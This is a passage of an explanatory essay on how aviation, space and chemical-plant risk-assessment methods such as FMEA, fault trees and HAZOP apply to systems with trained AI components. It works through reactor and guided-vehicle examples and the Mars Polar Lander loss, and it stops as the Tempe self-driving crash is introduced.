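# Applying risk assessment from aviation, space and chemical plants to AI-assisted systems, and the limits of human control over automation

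## The techniques, the industries that shaped them, and what they assume

Risk assessment in engineering means finding out how a machine, plant or service could hurt people, judging how likely that is, and deciding whether the precautions are good enough. Aviation, spaceflight and chemical processing each developed formal techniques for it in the second half of the twentieth century. Engineers have recently begun to put components that learn from data into the same kinds of system, and must now decide how far the older techniques still apply.

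### Vocabulary

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a reactor vessel above its safe temperature or an aircraft too low on its approach. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, trace that definition to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and list it beside looser ones, such as "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Combining severity with likelihood is more demanding, because the analyst must give likelihood a number, or at least a rank.

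A failure mode is a particular way a component can stop doing what it should. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and each has different consequences. A safeguard is any device or action that keeps a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. Relief valves and blast walls are safeguards, as is an alarm together with the operator who responds to it.

Engineers use safety integrity levels to grade how dependable a safeguard must be. *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, gives the figures for railway electronics. At level 1, the lowest, the standard allows one dangerous failure every 100,000 to one million hours. At level 4, it allows one every 100 million to one billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test a single device, so engineers work out the failure rate from the records of many similar parts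 and from the way the parts back each other up. They may then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where the techniques began

The US military published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. In an FMEA, engineers list each component's failure modes and trace their effects upward through the system. The space programme was using the method by 1966, when NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* gave guidelines for finding the Apollo hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. Criticality analysis ranks failure modes by how severe and how frequent they are. Barsalou (2024) notes in *75 Years of FMEAs* that some writers credit Ford with creating FMEA in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before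 then.

Fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event down to the combinations of failures that cause it, came out of the nuclear missile programme. Ericson (1999) credits the method to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories, who devised it around 1961 to examine the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The Air Force wanted to know, among other things, the probability of a launch that nobody had ordered. Boeing then applied the method to the entire missile. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide that replaced a 1966 edition, describes how the company's engineers adapted the method to the Supersonic Transport and other civil aircraft.

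The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In 1963 three people met there for three days a week over four months to study the design of a new phenol plant. At first they looked for alternatives to each feature of the design, but later they looked for deviations from the design, which is still the central part of the method. In 1974 an explosion destroyed the chemical works at Flixborough in England, and a one-week course on the procedure held soon afterwards filled up at once.

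Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models accident sequences and quantifies their likelihood and uncertainties. The first modern PRA was WASH-1400, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, its director, Norman Rasmussen of MIT, based the plan on fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. The data turned out to be sparse. *The Reactor Safety Study*, by Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the calculations supported. A review committee praised the method but criticized some of the numbers, and the NRC disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, a small loss of coolant and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400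 had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, though its absolute figures remained in doubt. Engineers have since had reason to rely on PRA more for finding weak points than for estimating absolute risk.

NASA followed a similar path. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a Johnson Space Center briefing (Boyer, 2018), the agency tried the approach on Apollo, believed the estimated risk was too high, and dropped quantitative assessment until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

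### A reactor that loses its cooling

Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat. A pump drives cooling water through a jacket around the vessel. If the water stops, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up, giving off heat faster. The pressure can then burst the vessel. The plant has two safeguards. A high-temperature alarm prompts an operator to start a standby pump, and an automatic trip shuts the feed valve if the temperature keeps climbing.

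A HAZOP team divides the plant drawings into sections, called nodes, and writes down what the designer intended at each one. It then pairs a short list of guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) with physical parameters such as flow, temperature, pressure and level. "No" with "flow" on the cooling line produces this row:

| Node and intent | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
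|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling line: carry water to the jacket | No flow | Pump stops; control valve closes | Temperature rises; runaway reaction; vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm and operator; automatic trip | Add a low-flow alarm, which would sound earlier |

The team goes on to "more flow", "less flow", "reverse flow" and the rest, then to the next node. A study of a medium-sized plant, with around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes about 40 meetings. The group normally includes a designer, an operator and a leader from outside the design team, because the guide words are only prompts for people who know the plant.

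An FMEA of the same plant starts from the parts. In the routine laid down in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the analyst first fixes the level of detail, from whole subsystems down to single parts, and defines what counts as a failure of each item. For every failure mode the analyst then records the effect on the item itself, on the assembly above it and on the system as a whole, with the means of detection and whatever an operator could do to soften the result. The severity grade reflects the worst consequence that could follow. One row might read:

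| Item | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the item | Effect one level up | Effect on the plant | Detection | Compensating action | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump | Stops while running | Motor burns out | No water delivered | Jacket removes no heat | Runaway reaction; vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm | Operator starts standby pump | Catastrophic |

Companies vary the columns of the FMEA table. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* reproduces an extract for a ship's ballast system that merges the failure mode with its cause. The logic stays the same, but it has a different starting point from HAZOP. The HAZOP row begins with missing flow and lists every cause of it, whereas the FMEA row begins with one pump, so a control valve that closes by itself needs its own row. An FMEA is therefore good at exposing single failure points, which are items whose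 failure brings down the system because nothing compensates for it. It is weaker on accidents that need two things to go wrong together.

Fault trees fill that gap. The analyst picks one unwanted event and works downward through logic gates. Boeing's guide has a short rule for choosing the gate: if an event would by itself cause the one above it, use OR; otherwise find the set of events that is necessary and sufficient, and join them with AND. With invented round numbers, and with no credit for the operator, the reactor's tree looks like this:

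- Reactor overheats with the feed still running (AND gate): 0.001 per year
  - Cooling stops (OR gate): 0.1 per year
    - Pump stops: 0.08 per year
    - Control valve closes by itself: 0.02 per year
  - Trip fails to shut the feed: 1 time in 100 when needed

At the OR gate the analyst adds 0.08 and 0.02 to get 0.1, or one loss of cooling every ten years. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because the analyst should subtract the chance that both occur in the same year, 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016, but engineers usually ignore this when the numbers are this small.) At the AND gate the analyst multiplies 0.1 by 0.01 to get 0.001, or one overheated reactor every thousand years.

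The figure for the trip depends on how often it is tested, because a trip can be broken for months without anyone noticing. Suppose it breaks silently once in fifty years, a rate of 0.02 per year, and technicians test it every twelve months. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time. Testing every six months would halve both that figure and the accident frequency. Boeing's engineers called the time a fault goes unnoticed the "effective fault duration" and thought it extremely important, since a failed monitor harms nobody until the thing it monitors fails too.

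A PRA links many such trees. The analyst draws an event tree, a timeline that starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard works or fails, and attaches a fault tree to each branch. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s, gives a similar answer with fewer steps. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts with control actions instead of component failures and asks how each action could be unsafe, even when every part works.

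### Why the methods worked at home

All these procedures assume a good deal about the system under study, and for a long time chemical plants, missiles and airliners largely met those assumptions.

These industries analyzed stable designs. A HAZOP team works from "frozen" drawings, and plant owners repeat the study during the life of a plant to catch later changes. The Department of Defense likewise required contractors to update the analysis whenever the design changed. The foreword to its standard acknowledges that the most common complaint about the method was that it did little to improve designs, chiefly because analysts finished too late and worked apart from the designers. Even when the hardware was stable, a correct analysis could come too late to inform design decisions.

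The quantities that mattered were physical ones, such as flow, temperature and pressure. Each has a unit, a sensor and a limit that an engineer can derive from the strength of steel or the chemistry of the mixture. "More temperature" therefore has a definite meaning, and a trip can compare the sensor reading with the limit.

Analysts also had failure records for parts. Boyer lists the sources a NASA analyst draws on, including the shuttle programme's own problem reports, manufacturers' data, offshore reliability handbooks, and general databases for mechanical and electrical parts. The same valve is used in many places, so analysts can combine its failures to estimate a rate. These records were always patchier than the finished calculations suggest. Boeing's guide warns that an engine fails more often at full power than at idle, and that the Navy and Air Force maintenance records of the day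 could not supply complete failure data by failure mode and level of stress. Boyer also lists expert opinion, which is the only source for some events.

Accident and incident reports helped where component data was lacking. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential accounts of what went wrong from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes records that combine coded fields (weather, light, phase of flight, failed components, human factors) with a narrative in the reporter's own words. In one of the paper's examples, a cargo flight climbs at night through icing conditions with a failed flight control computer and a breakdown in communication, a combination that no laboratory test of the computer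 would have produced.

Plants had the further advantage that they could be shut down safely. When the reactor's trip shuts off the feed, the reaction runs out of reactants and the vessel cools, though the owner loses a batch. A designer who can rely on such a safe state can have the plant shut down in many doubtful cases.

An aircraft in flight has no such state, since switching everything off would be catastrophic. Designers need functions that continue after a failure, so they duplicate equipment, and crews train to land with an engine out. Civil aviation engineers therefore begin with a functional hazard assessment, which grades how severe the effects would be if each of the aircraft's functions were lost or malfunctioned. They then check that the systems meet the resulting targets. Hussain and colleagues also describe a separate common cause analysis, which looks for single events that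 could defeat several supposedly independent systems.

Spacecraft fly too rarely for their flight record alone to give a precise estimate of risk. The space shuttle flew 135 missions and was lost on two of them, a rate of about 1.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 5 per cent, so the programme's entire thirty-year history leaves the risk per flight uncertain by a factor of more than twenty. Airlines and chemical companies can learn a great deal from counting past failures, but NASA has to build its estimate up from individual parts, using expert judgement where data are missing. Boyer therefore describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as inherently Bayesian, meaning that analysts start from a prior estimate and revise it as data arrive.

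### From advice to direct action

An AI-assisted system is a machine, plant or service in which a component trained on data advises people or acts for them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an autonomous machine as typically consisting of sensors, decision and control logic, communications and actuators. Several of these parts can contain a trained component, and its position largely determines how quickly an error causes harm.

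In the reactor, a trained model might use the temperature record to recommend a cooling rate, which the operator then sets by hand. It might instead move the control valve itself while the operator watches. It might also decide when to trip the feed, so the same component both runs the process and acts as its safety system. Engineers call the division of sensing, deciding, acting and recovering between machine and human the level of automation. The plant's risk would differ across these three arrangements even if the model and its error rate were the same.

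Some AI-assisted systems are far removed from controlling physical equipment. Mascia and colleagues built a tool in which a language model drafts hazard scenarios from past aviation reports. Each draft links to similar real events and is reviewed by an analyst, and the researchers state that the tool does not predict how likely an event is. A bad draft wastes the analyst's time or, more seriously, draws attention away from a hazard the tool left out. At the other extreme, some vehicles drive themselves within an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. The National Academies committee points out that the vehicle has to recognise for itself when it has left those conditions, and that if it uses a trained vision component to do so, that component's errors are also errors about where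 the safety analysis applies.

### Six premises

The techniques rest on the following assumptions, which engineers rarely write down because they were close enough to true for pumps and valves.

1. Failures can be listed. An FMEA is only as complete as its list of failure modes, and a HAZOP team can examine only the deviations that its guide words and experience bring up. Boyer is frank about the limit even for spacecraft: PRA handles combinations of component failures well and is typically ineffective at finding unknown or underappreciated risks, which often arise from interactions that nobody designed. For a trained component the difficulty starts earlier. The National Academies committee observes that its data serve as its specification, and that no feasible data set covers every combination of inputs.

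2. Harm comes from failure. FMEA depends on this most heavily, since an item that has not failed gets no row. Fault trees allow more room. Boeing's example of an aircraft leaving the runway includes a slippery surface and a crosswind, neither of which is a fault in the aircraft. How far that flexibility stretches is in dispute. Koessler and Schuett report that Barrett and Baum had recommended fault trees and event trees for catastrophic risks from AI, and they themselves judge the two methods too simple to give deep insight on their own, because such risks also involve economic, political and social factors.

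3. Rates can be estimated. This is easiest for random failures, which come from physical wear or chance and recur often enough to count. A systematic failure is one that design, specification or training has built in, and it recurs whenever its trigger does, so its frequency depends on how often the world supplies the trigger. The 1980 military standard states that it "does not apply to software". It gives no reason in that passage, but a plausible one is that software does not wear out and its failures are all systematic.

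4. Safeguards are independent. The multiplication at the AND gate is valid only if a loss of cooling leaves the trip as likely to work as before. One power cut that stops the pump and blinds the trip would make the answer of once in a thousand years badly wrong. Boyer gives a numerical case with two valves, each of which fails once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. With a modest allowance for shared causes, the figure becomes 48 times higher.

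5. The system stays as assessed. The older industries do change their designs, and they cope by repeating the analysis. What they rely on is that somebody decides on each change and tells the analysts. The National Academies committee expects something different of trained components in open environments, where new kinds of object keep appearing: a continuing cycle of detecting novelty, collecting data and retraining, with fresh verification data each time.

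6. A person can intervene. The Department of Defense defines a compensating provision as an action that an operator can take to cancel or soften a failure, and gives it a place in the analysis. In the reactor this means somebody who hears the alarm, believes it, and reaches the standby pump before the reaction runs away. Boeing's engineers tried to put figures on that kind of performance by sampling representative crews in flight simulators. They found the work slow and "sometimes painful", and they did not expect ever to analyse a human being with the accuracy possible for a mechanical part.

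## Listing the ways an AI component can fail

An FMEA depends on its list of failure modes, and for a valve the list is short. An experienced engineer might list sticking, leaking and moving too slowly, and then have nothing to add. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a study of fault diagnosis in factories, describes the list of potential failures from an FMEA as exhaustive.

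A component that detects people in camera images can miss a person, report one who is not there, put a person in the wrong place or answer too late. The causes of these failures are harder to list. A valve sticks because of corrosion, debris or a dead actuator, and engineers can address each cause with a remedy such as a coating, a filter or an inspection. The detector misses a person because of something about the image, and there are too many possible images to list. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) calculates that an 8-bit image of only 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms.

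Testers normally handle a large set of inputs by sorting them into classes whose members should behave alike, then trying one input from each class. Zendel and colleagues point out that such classes are hard to define for images, because there is no obvious mathematical description of every picture that shows a tree. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who deal with harms from AI systems in their work. One of them said that nobody can give a model "all the examples that are going to happen in the world".

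### Why taking a network apart does not produce a list

When a component has too many failure modes to handle, engineers usually break it into parts and examine each one. A pump has a motor, a shaft, a seal and an impeller, each designed for a specific job. But a neural network is made of layers of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and no designer gives any single one a job. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A network may misread an image even though no part has broken and every multiplication is correct, and the same weights may have given a correct answer a moment earlier.

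Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried the division anyway in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it with a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector. They treat each layer as a HAZOP node if the network has up to five layers, but group the layers of a larger network into blocks by function, such as feature extraction, and apply guide words to each block.

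The paper shows six rows on the network's internals, and three of them list "wrong outputs" as the resulting hazard. In one row, the cause of imprecise feature extraction is too few layers, and the recommended fix is to add more. Other rows give the learning rate or the size of a filter as the cause. This is reasonable advice about building a network, but the network has the same layers and filters on dives when the vehicle docks perfectly. None of the six rows lists a scene in which the detector would fail, such as murky water or a dock with a broken light. Martelaro and colleagues heard of the same trouble in industry, where people doing hazard analysis struggled to break AI systems into components to find the source of a problem.

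### New guide words on a factory floor

HAZOP is another way to find failures, because it does not start from a list of broken parts. But its original guide words were made for flows and pressures. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concluded that HAZOP could not be applied to vehicles without changes, since the standard has no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks.

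Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes some for industry. Chambers works for the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, although the presentation does not set out the regulator's policy. Its example is an automated guided vehicle, a small self-driving flatbed that carries raw materials to machines in a factory and takes the finished parts onward. The vehicle finds its way with cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), without wires or magnetic tracks in the floor. An AI "black-box" makes all the steering and speed decisions while people, pallets and other vehicles move around it. Four of the HAZOP rows, slightly shortened, read:

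| Part and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: sensor input | Misinterpretation | Takes a reflective floor for open space | Glare; sensor calibration drift | Collision with people or structures | Remote override; emergency stop | Check sensor data in real time; test in more environments |
| Path planning: model confidence | Overconfidence | Attempts risky manoeuvres near obstacles | Poor validation of confidence scores | Collision; damaged goods | Human supervisor; fixed operating zones | Build uncertainty estimates into planning |
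| Control system: algorithm state | Drift | Movements grow erratic over time | Changed surroundings; ageing equipment | Unpredictable behaviour; minor collisions | Software updates; monitoring | Detect drift in real time |
| Decision-making: feature importance | Generalisation failure | Responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Too few novel scenarios in training | Deadlock; manual intervention | Manual override | Build better simulations |

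The team works through the first row much as it would for the reactor's cooling line. It picks a node (navigation) and a parameter (sensor input) and asks how the vehicle could misinterpret that input. Somebody who has seen light bounce off a polished floor suggests glare. The factory can now run a specific test for glare, which the guide words "more" and "less" might never have led to. Another of Chambers's rows lists poor detection of dark-coloured objects under the guide word "bias amplification", and a factory can test for that too.

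The new words are much broader than the old ones, though. "Less flow" describes a measured quantity moving in one direction, and a flow meter will show it. "Misinterpretation" covers many errors, which might include misreading a wet patch, a sheet of plastic film or a glass door, and the worksheet will list only those that somebody in the room thinks of. The row for "generalisation failure" in effect covers everything the team did not think of. "Overconfidence" is more precise because engineers can measure it. If the planner gives paths a 99 per cent chance of being clear, they should turn out clear 99 times in a hundred.

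There is also no rule for choosing the guide words. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) notes that adapting them to a new field depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study, and that the number of combinations grows rapidly when analysts consider too many deviations. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses a HAZOP variant designed for digital systems, and likewise finds that the result depends on how creatively the analysts apply the words. Chemical HAZOPs have always depended on the analysts in this way, but a chemical team could draw on decades of experience with similar vessels and pumps. Few people have that much experience of how trained components fail in factories.

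### Analysing the training instead of the model

Building a model takes a limited number of steps, even though its behaviour may have no natural list of failures. Qi and colleagues therefore add two levels above the inside of the network. The system level covers users, hardware and data transmission. The machine-learning lifecycle level covers data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of settings and deployment.

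At the lifecycle level, Qi and colleagues give some old guide words new meanings. "Less", which in a chemical plant could mean too little of an additive, now means too little data. They also add new words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. In the row that applies "wrong" to labelling, a person mislabels images, the detector's accuracy falls, and the remedy is to check the labels. They call low accuracy a latent hazard because it cannot hurt anyone until the vehicle acts on a wrong answer.

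They then try to connect the levels by matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level may be linked to "no action" at the system level, where the current pushes an idle vehicle off course. They concede that this works only if experts describe the same cause in identical words, which they may not do. They also assume that hazards are easier to deal with at the higher levels, so an analyst may never need to look inside the network.

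In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues analyse the process of developing and running a model, not its internal workings. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. They adapt process FMEA, which carmakers use on production lines and in which each row covers a step in making the product. Their version divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, with failure modes and remedies already filled in. If data collection runs late, for instance, the team may train the model on data from the wrong season, so requests should specify the season, place and time of day. If the test data derive from the training data, the results will look better than they should, so the team needs an independent test set. If the model keeps learning in service, it may learn something that nobody has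 tested, and the recommended remedy is to switch that learning off.

According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the specification ISO/PAS 8800 now recommends safety analysis of a data set's requirements, design and implementation. A HAZOP of the data might reveal, for example, that the set has no pictures of pedestrians at night.

A team can finish an analysis of eleven steps, which is an advantage over an open-ended list of images, but some of the ready-made remedies are weak. For inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of the quantities that the model learns from), Schmitt and colleagues recommend recording every transformation, which helps people trace a mistake afterwards but does not prevent it. The larger problem is that people cannot predict which events on the road a flaw in one step will cause. An inspector on a production line can measure a badly drilled hole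 and say which assemblies it will spoil, but nobody can look at a batch of missing values and say which pedestrian the finished model will overlook. A team that carries out all eleven steps well may still produce a vehicle that misreads a shiny floor.

The lists also get longer as the systems do more. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents an "AI-FMEA" that includes failures caused by data, models, software tools, human and organisational processes, attackers and governance. It adds failures of planning and action for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and failures of communication and collective behaviour that appear only in groups of agents. Some entries are ordinary software faults, such as a timeout or a change in the format that another program expects, which engineers can list and test for in the usual way.

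### Scoring the vehicle's failure modes

A team with a long list has to decide what to fix first. Many companies give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, for likelihood of occurrence and for difficulty of detection, with 10 the worst in each case. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number. Schmitt and colleagues keep this practice, and so does Chambers in the FMECA of the guided vehicle:

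| Part | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system | Misinterprets its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Data pipeline | Training data contaminated | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Navigation control | Planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Decision-making AI | Attack on sensor input | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

In the vision system's row, the causes are unfamiliar lighting and unusual poses, and the effects include failing to detect a person in the vehicle's path. The only controls are human monitoring and basic alarms. Chambers recommends software that spots anomalies in the sensor data as it arrives, and tougher testing in varied surroundings.

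Two of the entries, the attack and the contaminated data, are causes rather than failure modes in the usual sense. A person carries out the attack on the vehicle, and the data were contaminated before the vehicle existed. The effects of both overlap with those of other rows. For example, the attack and the misinterpretation can each lead to the vehicle not detecting an obstacle, so this dangerous outcome is split across two rows and neither row reflects its full risk.

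The attack comes last despite having the highest severity score, 10. The ranking's more basic fault is that it multiplies ordinal scores, which put categories in order without measuring how far apart they are. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains why the results therefore mean little. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, like length or weight.

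Chambers's figures show how much the ranking depends on the labels. Suppose the team calls its top severity grade 20 instead of 10. The grades stay in the same order, and the team's judgment of the vehicle is unchanged, but the attack now scores 20 × 2 × 8 = 320 and moves from last place to first. The attack may deserve to be last, since a rare event can matter less than a frequent one that is nearly as bad, but the multiplication is not evidence for that ranking.

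Wheeler also counts 1,000 combinations of three scores from 1 to 10 but only 120 different products, so very different problems can receive the same priority. Fifteen combinations give 360. One of them, 10 × 9 × 4, describes a car defect that is dangerous without warning and affects about one vehicle in three, although engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it before production. Another, 4 × 9 × 10, describes a fit-and-finish defect that is just as common and impossible to catch at the design stage.

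Wheeler would write the scores side by side, severity first, and sort the codes. The attack (10-2-8) would then come first, followed by the vision system (9-5-7), the data pipeline (8-3-9) and navigation (7-4-6). One reader of the column objected that an item scored 8-1-1 would outrank one scored 7-9-9, which is only one grade less severe but happens all the time and is almost impossible to detect. Other readers replied that sensible teams already deal with every high severity score first, whatever the product of the three scores. That practice is probably the safest of the three, because teams use the scores to start a discussion rather than to settle it. For the product to have a real meaning, it would have to be calculated from measured quantities, such as events per year and the cost of each event, and rates are hard to measure for a trained component.

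Chambers calls these worksheets "conceptual". The assessment covers only AI-related hazards and excludes hardware and "crossover" faults. The presentation describes the case study as practical evidence for the adapted methods, including a fault tree and a LOPA sheet, but it reports no trials and no record of the vehicle in service. The scores therefore illustrate how a team would fill in the form and are not estimates for a real vehicle.

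### Whether FMEA belongs here at all

Khlaaf rejects using FMEA to list the ways an AI component can fail. The software security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it appeared as a preprint only in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that FMEA works for hardware because engineers know what each part is for and have measured how often it fails, whereas software failures are systematic. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it misses behaviour that appears only in the system as a whole. Khlaaf suspects that the term "software FMEA" has misled people, since it usually refers to the low-level programming of industrial controllers and configurable chips. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for hardware components, as part of a wider assessment of the system.

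Khlaaf proposes starting that wider assessment from the system's operational design domain. Assessors go through categories such as the application, the people involved and how harm could occur, and look for hazards in each combination. In one example, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid number that reaches the speed limit setting, and the car accelerates out of control. This approach directs assessors to harm in a particular setting, which a table of network layers cannot do. However, it still depends on a list, and assessors can leave items off it.

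Khlaaf's objection succeeds if an FMEA is meant to prove that engineers have found every important way a component can fail, and none of the adapted versions overcomes it. But an FMEA meant to help people improve a design can be useful even with many entries missing. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this second use in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*. They simulated 13 realistic faults in the motor control of an electric bicycle, and in five cases the effects differed from what the engineers had expected. The engineers learned something about their design even though nobody claimed that the 13 faults were a complete list. The bicycle is an easier case than the guided vehicle, because the faults were well defined and the team could insert them one at a time.

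*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) similarly argues that, for systems with trained components, hazard analysis with minor changes can anticipate harms early enough for developers to design controls against them, and that language models can reduce the effort. It is a position paper whose worked illustration shows that the approach is feasible but doesn't measure how well it works. Even Wheeler, who says he never uses FMEAs, told a reader that an imperfect one "beats the alternative of doing nothing" before production starts.

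Schmitt and colleagues suggest that a completed ML FMEA could support the claim, in a safety case, that a team developed its model "with the highest level of rigor". It can show that the team considered eleven steps and wrote down what it did about them, but it cannot show that no important failure remains.

### How many real failures the lists catch

No published study appears to have measured what share of an AI system's failures in service were already listed in an adapted HAZOP or FMEA. Schmitt and colleagues say their method still lacks a proof of concept.

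Zendel and colleagues came closest to a test when they spent a year applying HAZOP to computer vision. They took their nodes mostly from the physical scene: the light sources, the air or water that the light crosses, the objects and the camera. Many of the parameters can therefore be measured, as they could in the chemical plant. The team combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words into 884 pairs, and several specialists interpreted each pair separately before comparing notes. This produced 947 entries, such as a lamp flickering 50 times a second or one object completely hiding another.

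They then marked where hazards from the list occurred in well-known collections of test images, and ran six programs that judge depth by comparing the views from two cameras. The programs did worse at the marked places than on average. The entries therefore describe real difficulties, which no one has shown for the guide words on the factory floor. But the researchers looked only at hazards already on the list, and a program could fail just as badly in places that no entry describes. This comparison would not reveal those failures.

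To count them, somebody would have to fix the list before a system enters service, record every failure for at least a year, and check how many matched a row specific enough to have prompted a remedy. A row such as "generalisation failure" would not qualify, because almost any failure would match it. Few companies seem ready to do this. The practitioners whom Martelaro and colleagues interviewed mostly kept their hazard records in spreadsheets. One had designed a new method of hazard analysis and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated to finish in the time available.

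## Harm that occurs when no component has failed

An FMEA has no row for a component that does what it should, even if somebody gets hurt as a result. Engineers can accept that gap as long as correct behaviour is nearly always safe, as it usually is for a pump.

Reliability is the probability that a component performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions, whereas safety is about whether the whole system harms anyone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI and begins with her lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In the chemical reactor with its cooling jacket, a trip that shuts off the feed every few days for no reason is unreliable and the owner loses batches, but the vessel does not overheat. A feed pump that never stops is perfectly reliable, but it will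 keep feeding the reaction after the cooling water has gone.

Khlaaf distinguishes a system requirement, which states what a system is meant to do, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may cause in doing it. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must get into the right lane for an approaching turn. A car that swerves in front of a lorry to get there still meets the system requirement. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if this would make any road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

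An engineer can turn that limit into a distance. Suppose a vehicle in the next lane is closing at 10 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres to match speeds, and a driver who takes one second to react adds another 10 metres. The self-driving car may therefore move over only if the gap is at least 35 metres. Nobody could have worked out that figure from the instruction to get into the right lane.

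Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for equating safety with "value alignment", which means making a system's goals match human values. Khlaaf treats alignment as one more system requirement. A system that meets a well-meant requirement can still hurt people, so it needs a separate risk assessment.

### Mars, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared while landing in December 1999. Its computer was supposed to cut the descent engines once sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors probably gave a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the computer registered a touchdown. Thomas Young, who chaired an independent review of the Mars programme, gave Congress this explanation in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, based on tests documented in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of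 the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the engines probably stopped about 130 feet up, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

On this account, no part had broken. The sensors responded to leg movement, the software commanded the engines to shut down when it received a touchdown signal, and the engines did so. Engineers knew that unfolding legs could trigger the sensors, but the software's written requirements did not describe that event. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributes the loss to missing code and inadequate testing, among other things. It is fair to call that a software fault, although the code was missing only by comparison with what the mission needed.

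An FMEA row for "sensor signals touchdown too early" would have exposed the danger. But the analyst would probably have treated the early signal as a rare fault, even though it could happen in an ordinary landing with working sensors.

The explanation is uncertain because the lander sent back no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony before the House Science Committee* lists other causes the board thought plausible. One was a surface too rough for the lander's design, which also would not have required a broken part.

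### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), rules out the car's mechanical condition as a factor.

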